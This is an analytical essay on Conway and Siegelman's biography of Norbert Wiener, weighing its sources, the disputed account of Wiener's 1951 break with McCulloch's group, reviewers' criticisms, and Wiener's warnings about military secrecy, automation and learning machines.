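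Wiener was also a good subject for journalists because people had largely forgotten him. When the mathematician Philip Davis was writing his review for SIAM News, the newspaper of a society of applied mathematicians, he assumed that his readers knew all about Wiener. A longtime member of the society told him that younger people knew the name only as an adjective, as in "Wiener process". *The Inner Turbulence of Genius* (Davis, 2005) therefore begins by explaining who Wiener was. Conway and Siegelman make this neglect their theme from the opening pages, where they introduce "a dark hero who has fallen through the cracks in the information age".

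The timing fits their account fairly well. *Cybernought* (2005), a scathing review in MIT Technology Review, quotes their statement that the biography was "eight years in the making and a dozen more in the planning". Counting back from 2005, the work began in 1997. If the dozen years came before that, the idea dates from about 1985, soon after the paperback of *Holy Terror*. This is an inference, and "planning" could mean anything from a research proposal to an occasional conversation. If it is right, though, the pair thought of Wiener well before the World Wide Web made the history of the information age a popular subject.

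### In the archive

In a box of Wiener's papers in the MIT archives, Conway and Siegelman found a yellowed page from the *New York World* of 7 October 1906. The headline was "The Most Remarkable Boy in the World", and the picture showed a small boy, the eleven-year-old Wiener, standing on a pile of great books. The newspaper described his eyes as "almost uncanny in their gaze". Conway and Siegelman recounted the discovery in a keynote address to a conference on Wiener in Boston in June 2014, and later published a shortened version of the address, *Reintroducing Wiener* (2015).

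In the keynote they said that this was the day the arc of Wiener's life became clear to them. They were already reading his papers, so it can't be the reason they chose him, but it helps to explain the shape of the biography. The first chapter takes the headline as its title and the last is called "Childhood's End", according to the table of contents in the library catalogue of the Canadian Centre for Architecture. They had decided to tell the story of a man whose upbringing as a prodigy affected him all his life.

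Wiener had told some of that story himself in two memoirs, *Ex-Prodigy* (1953) and *I Am a Mathematician* (1956). They are the best source for how he understood his own life, but they could not cover his last eight years, and he wrote them while his wife and daughters were alive to read them.

Two biographers had written about Wiener before *Dark Hero*. Steve Heims published *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* in 1980. In his review of *Dark Hero*, Dyson described Heims's book as a contest between a good scientist and an evil one. Heims objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that most of the book was about other things, including the two men's friendship and their shared interest in biology, and that he had called it a "double-biographical essay" in the preface. Pesi Masani, a mathematician who had written papers with Wiener, published *Norbert Wiener, 1894–1964*, which library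 records and reviewers date to 1989 or 1990. Davis recommended Masani to anyone who wanted formulas and theorems. Alexander Brown (2006), reviewing *Dark Hero* for Physics Today, wrote that Heims had covered Wiener's politics and Masani his science.

Conway and Siegelman had material on Wiener's private life that the earlier biographers lacked. His daughters, Barbara and Peggy, talked to them, and the family opened its records. Brown noted that the daughters' material became public only after the death of their mother, Margaret, from whom they were estranged. Conway and Siegelman also interviewed Wiener's colleagues, including Jerome Lettvin, a member of the McCulloch group, the brain researchers with whom Wiener broke in 1951. According to the synopsis at the online library Bookshare, they also used newly declassified FBI and CIA documents. Davis, who had sat in on one of Wiener's courses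 in 1950, learned from the book that the FBI had taken an interest in him. The French cybernetician Robert Vallée, who had also known Wiener, thought the most original part of the book was its account of how far family life had affected Wiener. He also found the science accurate and clear (Vallée 2006).

The publisher advertised "exclusive access" to Wiener's closest family, friends and colleagues, and Dyson credited the pair with interviewing most of the surviving witnesses. Wiener's niece Hope Franklin O'Neill disputed this in The New York Review of Books in September 2005. She wrote that Conway and Siegelman had never contacted her or Wiener's two other nieces, all still living, and that the book quoted few of his really distinguished younger colleagues. O'Neill had been Peggy's classmate and as a child had often spent a summer week with the Wieners. She was loyal to her aunt and uncle,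 so her memories would have needed checking too. But the new material was mostly about life inside that house, and apart from the daughters there can't have been many people left who had stayed there.

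## Dark Hero of the Information Age (2005) and Wiener's warnings

In *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, Conway and Siegelman argue mainly that Wiener's upbringing as a child prodigy shaped both his work and his lifelong troubles, and that his break with the McCulloch group in 1951 ended cybernetics as a unified field. They also offer an explanation for the break, which had puzzled Wiener's colleagues for half a century. Davis believed that this explanation had never been published before.

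### A prodigy's education

According to Vallée's summary of the book, Wiener was reading at three, reciting Greek and Latin at five and studying algebra, geometry and physics at nine. In a passage of *Ex-Prodigy* that Dyson quotes, Wiener recalled that his father, Leo, began lessons gently but lost his temper at the first mathematical mistake. Leo raged, Wiener wept and his mother tried to defend him. Leo told newspapers and magazines that the boy had no unusual gift and owed his success to better training. Wiener thought this gave the public the impression that his failures were his own but his successes were his father's.

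Conway and Siegelman trace Wiener's later depressions and his suspicion of powerful institutions to these years. The link is plausible, but one person's life isn't enough evidence to establish it. Dyson left open whether the mood swings came from Leo's training or from a genetic predisposition, and Leo, as both father and teacher, could have been the source of either. Glanville also saw a benefit in Leo's teaching, which made Wiener a linguist with very wide interests. A mathematician with narrower interests might not have noticed that engineers and physiologists were describing the same mechanisms.

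Wiener also had grievances from adult life. According to Glanville, Conway and Siegelman think he came to fear the misuse of his work partly because the establishment kept preferring worse work to his. Their example is his wartime gun-aiming system, which Glanville describes as about ten times more accurate than the Bell design that the army chose. However, when Wiener tested his ideas in a darkened classroom in 1942 by trying to make one spotlight track another, he couldn't get it to work, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books essay on two histories of cybernetics. Dyson thought neither system could bring down aircraft reliably before 1944, when shells with proximity fuses, which explode near a target without hitting it, became available. It is therefore unclear whether Wiener was treated unfairly, though he may well have felt that he was.

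### The accusation

McCulloch had moved from Illinois to MIT to work with Wiener on how feedback operates in nerve cells and brains. He brought younger colleagues, including Pitts and Lettvin, whom Wiener called "the boys". In 1951 Wiener suddenly wrote an angry letter to the president of MIT cutting all ties with McCulloch and his colleagues. He never told McCulloch why. Davis writes that McCulloch went through a long depression and that Pitts fell apart completely.

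Conway and Siegelman blame Wiener's wife, Margaret. In their account, which Dean (2005) summarizes in her New York Times review, *A Brilliant Mind and an Anguished Life*, Margaret wanted to be the wife of an eminent professor and preside over an intellectual salon. She disliked McCulloch's drinking and bohemian habits and feared that he would threaten her husband's standing at MIT, so she tried to stop the group from moving there. When that failed, she told Wiener that one or more of the boys had seduced their elder daughter, Barbara. In Dyson's retelling, she said this at a dinner with colleagues in Mexico, and the seduction had supposedly happened when Barbara was a teenager staying at McCulloch's house. Wiener believed her and did not try to check.

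According to Brown, Lettvin thought the accusation was a lie. Brown found the argument that Margaret had caused the break compelling. Dyson also wrote that the story had no basis in fact, but he was uneasy about the evidence that Margaret had ever told it, which came from one man. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth described the dinner to Lettvin and others ten years later. That several people heard his story is good evidence that he told it, but he is still the only source for what Margaret said.

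By the time Conway and Siegelman began work, most of the people involved were dead. McCulloch and Pitts had died in 1969, Rosenblueth in 1970 and Margaret in 1989. The pair's keynote address in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) cites an interview with Wiener's engineer colleague Julian Bigelow from 28 April 1999. If they spoke to Lettvin at about the same time, he was recalling a conversation from almost forty years earlier about a dinner ten years before that. Lettvin had also belonged to the group that Margaret accused, so he had a reason to want the charge to be false. The obituary *Jerome Y. Lettvin* notes that his memory was faulty at some points in an autobiographical piece from 1998. The example concerned other people's views on animal experiments, so it is only a mild reason for caution about his account of the break.

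Rosenblueth was at least well placed to know. He was Wiener's close friend, and Wiener dedicated *Cybernetics* (1948) to him, calling him "for many years my companion in science". Dyson thought it possible but unlikely that Rosenblueth had a hidden motive for inventing the story. The daughters' accounts make the story more believable, because they said their mother made false sexual accusations against them too. But they were estranged from her, and Dyson pointed out that she could no longer answer and had left no friend to speak for her.

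Wiener's niece Hope Franklin O'Neill, whom Conway and Siegelman had not interviewed, defended Margaret in her letter to The New York Review of Books. O'Neill had visited Margaret several times in her last decade and called her the most stable member of the family. She rejected the portrait of her aunt as "frigid or evilly scheming or crazy or quasi-Nazi". The last term refers to the book's account of Margaret as an admirer of Hitler who kept two copies of *Mein Kampf* in her bedroom. O'Neill also objected that Conway and Siegelman had relied heavily on personal interviews without seeking the widest range of people. Her letter doesn't mention the dinner in Mexico, and her impressions of Margaret's character can't settle what Margaret said to her husband one evening in 1951.

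There may have been other reasons for the break. Vallée describes complicated scientific and personal matters between McCulloch and the Wieners, and mentions that Pitts's carelessness had deprived Wiener of recognition for reaching some ideas before Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Wiener was sensitive about credit, so he could already have been angry with the group. Margaret's accusation is still the best explanation offered for such a sudden and complete break, but it is only probable and depends on one man's report.

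Later writers have tended to drop the word "probable". In *The Man Who Tried to Redeem the World with Logic*, a blog post recommending Amanda Gefter's article about Pitts, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says flatly that Wiener disowned Pitts because of a lie Wiener's wife made up.

### Whether the break ended cybernetics

Brown reports Conway and Siegelman's argument that the break doomed cybernetics as a unified field because McCulloch's team turned away from Wiener's ideas. Glanville took a different argument from the same book, that Wiener deprived cybernetics of support by refusing to work with business, resisting the American government and promoting the field in the Soviet Union. Both could be true, but the damage would have begun at different times. Wiener had announced his refusal to cooperate with the government by January 1947, four years before the accusations against the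 boys.

Cybernetics also continued long after 1951. The Macy meetings ran until 1953, and by 1960 the subject had appeared on the covers of national weeklies, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. Heinz von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958. The CIA helped to organise the American Society for Cybernetics, partly in response to Soviet interest in the subject. Lettvin became a leading experimental biologist. The claim that cybernetics ended in 1951 is therefore true only in the narrow sense that Wiener and the brain researchers at MIT were no longer trying to build one science together.

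Dyson had a more technical explanation for the decline. Wiener intended cybernetics to cover both analogue signals, such as a continuously varying voltage, and digital ones made of zeros and ones, but he wrote about it almost entirely in analogue terms. In 1948 Shannon published a digital theory of communication that was clear and easy to apply. Over the next ten years, digital computers spread and analogue ones became obsolete. Engineers learned Shannon's theory as part of their training and forgot cybernetics.

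The historian Ronald Kline, in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), put more weight on the popularity of cybernetics. Words such as "feedback" and "information" passed into everyday speech, so they no longer belonged to a particular science, while science fiction and the counterculture made some scholars wary of the field. According to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in Issues in Science and Technology, Kline also thought cybernetics suffered from being too many things at once, including a field of study, a philosophy and a fad. Glanville, who found Conway and Siegelman's account "too simple and too unitary", offered two further causes: many cyberneticians had neglected their subject, and what he called the Mansfield Agreement had cut off government money, most of it military.

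Shannon's rival theory was three years old when Wiener wrote his letter, and the funding cut came later. The break probably did serious harm to the work on the brain, but a reconciliation probably wouldn't have kept engineers from choosing Shannon's theory or kept cybernetics out of science fiction. One admirer of *Dark Hero* didn't accept that cybernetics had died, and called it "alive and well" in a letter that appears in the Cybernetics Society's *Recent Reviews of "Dark Hero of the Information Age"*.

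### What the reviewers objected to

The mathematicians who reviewed the book disagreed about what a biography of Wiener should be. Steven Krantz (2007) complained that Conway and Siegelman spent far more time on Wiener's inner life than on his mathematics, and that they had set out to show he was "in essence, crazy". Krantz insisted that Wiener was also a fine scholar and an inspiring teacher, but granted that the book gave a keen sense of the man outside his work. Davis liked the book for its picture of the man. As students, he and his friends had laughed at Wiener as an eccentric. He learned from the book that Wiener had been at a very low point in 1950, when Davis sat in on his lectures.

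Brown's objection to the book's structure is more damaging to its argument. He noticed that Margaret drops out of the story after 1951, when the book turns to Wiener's travels in India and the Soviet Union. If family life explains Wiener's career, it should help explain those years too, but Brown couldn't see how they connected to Wiener as a husband and father. He still considered the book a valuable contribution to the history of cybernetics at MIT.

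Mark Williams, in MIT Technology Review, thought Conway and Siegelman could neither think deeply nor write well. As proof he quoted their sentence about a dark hero who has fallen through the cracks. Publishers Weekly had quoted the same sentence with approval, as part of what it called a "compelling, readable portrait". Williams spent most of his review retelling Wiener's life and never mentioned Margaret or the break, so his review is little help in judging the book's evidence.

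Krantz also noted that the pair presented Wiener as the father of information theory. In their keynote, they went further and said there was no rigorous science of communication before him. Kline treats Wiener and Shannon as having discovered the theory at the same time, but with opposite ideas of what "information" meant. For Shannon, information was the range of possibilities from which a sender picks a message. For Wiener, it was the message itself, and disorder was the noise. Conway and Siegelman have a good case that people forgot Wiener's share of the work, but that case holds even if Shannon shared the discovery.

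According to Conway and Siegelman's American Society for Cybernetics profile, the Italian edition of *Dark Hero of the Information Age* came out at the Genoa Science Festival in November 2005 and won an honourable mention in May 2006 in the Premio Letterario Serono, a prize for books that combine science and literature. They went back to Genoa that year for a conference on robotics and ethics sponsored by the European Union.

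### Military research and secrecy

Wiener began warning the public after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thought the government had committed a crime, and he feared that computers and automatic machinery could lead to something worse if scientists kept working in secret for armies and corporations. In January 1947 he published "A Scientist Rebels" in *The Atlantic Monthly*.

In their 2014 keynote, Conway and Siegelman said Wiener declared in this article that he would no longer allow "irresponsible militarists" to use any of his work to create bigger and more lethal weapons. Wiener's sentence, as Dyson quotes it, is narrower. He wrote that he did not expect to publish any future work "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". That sentence doesn't cover work he had already done, and Conway and Siegelman added the reference to bigger and more lethal weapons.

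Wiener's behaviour was closer to their version. In late 1946, according to Davis, he refused to let the aircraft company Boeing see his classified wartime monograph on prediction, which readers called the "Yellow Peril" after its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. Davis thought the refusal was hard to reconcile with Wiener's belief that scientific information should be open to everyone. After the monograph came out as an ordinary book in 1949, Wiener could still refuse to help the military himself, but he couldn't have kept Boeing or anyone else from using his mathematics.

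Wiener's position also drew the FBI's attention. Conway and Siegelman give two chapters to the years when anti-communist investigators treated him as a suspect. The pressure eased at the end of 1954. Wiener did not admire the Soviet system. He told the Russians that science must be free of political ideology and predicted that rigid governments that allowed no corrective feedback from below would collapse.

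### Jobs and learning machines

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener predicted that intelligent machines would cause unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He compared automatic machines to slaves and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. If a machine can do a clerk's work for two dollars an hour, the clerk can keep the job only by accepting that wage. Wiener's answer was a society with values "other than buying or selling". He also thought automation could do great good, for example by letting poor countries industrialise without the miseries of the nineteenth century.

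Conway and Siegelman conceded in the keynote that many people still considered the unemployment prediction overblown, but they thought events increasingly supported it. They cited Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who had reported that computing, robotics and automation software were now destroying jobs faster than they created them. They also said that American manufacturing jobs were disappearing faster than in the Great Depression. This is weak support, because factories also close due to foreign competition, and a country can lose many factory jobs without the mass unemployment that Wiener predicted. Conway and Siegelman also did not mention a forecast of Wiener's that had failed. Dyson had pointed out nine years earlier that Wiener feared a few giant computers would decide the fate of whole societies, and that small, cheap machines in private hands had prevented this.

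Conway and Siegelman's main source on machines that learn was *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener's last popular book. The golem of Jewish legend is an artificial servant, and Davis explains Wiener's version as a device that nobody can turn off once it has started. Conway and Siegelman quoted Wiener's warning that such technology is "a two-edged sword, and sooner or later it will cut you deep". In their summary of his conditions, the technology would become such a sword without perfect programming and tireless human oversight.

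They then said that today's robots have exactly the capacities for autonomous learning and self-programming that "Wiener worried about most". A thermostat follows a rule its maker chose, but a learning machine changes its own rule with experience, so its maker may not know what it will do next. But they cited nothing by Wiener to show that this worried him most. His best-known acts of protest, turning down Boeing and writing "A Scientist Rebels", came from his distrust of the people who would control the technology, which may have worried him more.

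Much of the rest of the keynote is about what Conway and Siegelman thought Wiener would make of the present. They believed he would be delighted by modern artificial limbs. This is a safe guess, since Davis had heard him give a major mathematical lecture on artificial limbs in 1949, ignoring a heckler who wanted to know where the mathematics was. They also believed he would hate cybercrime and be at odds with every military over "intelligent cyberwarfare weapons systems", which they said were prone to tragic errors. They cited his remark that scientific warfare was driving humanity "head over heels into the ocean of our own destruction". Wiener wrote that long before cyberwarfare existed, so applying it to such weapons is their own inference. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's editors fairly called this part of the talk "informed speculation" in *21CW* (2017).

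Conway and Siegelman closed by saying that Wiener gave people tools and guidance that may yet "help tip the balance toward our continued existence on this earth". In their reference list, they attribute the quotation to *Nature's Gambit*, a 1986 book about child prodigies by David Feldman and Lynn Goldsmith, though a listener could easily have thought the words were Wiener's.
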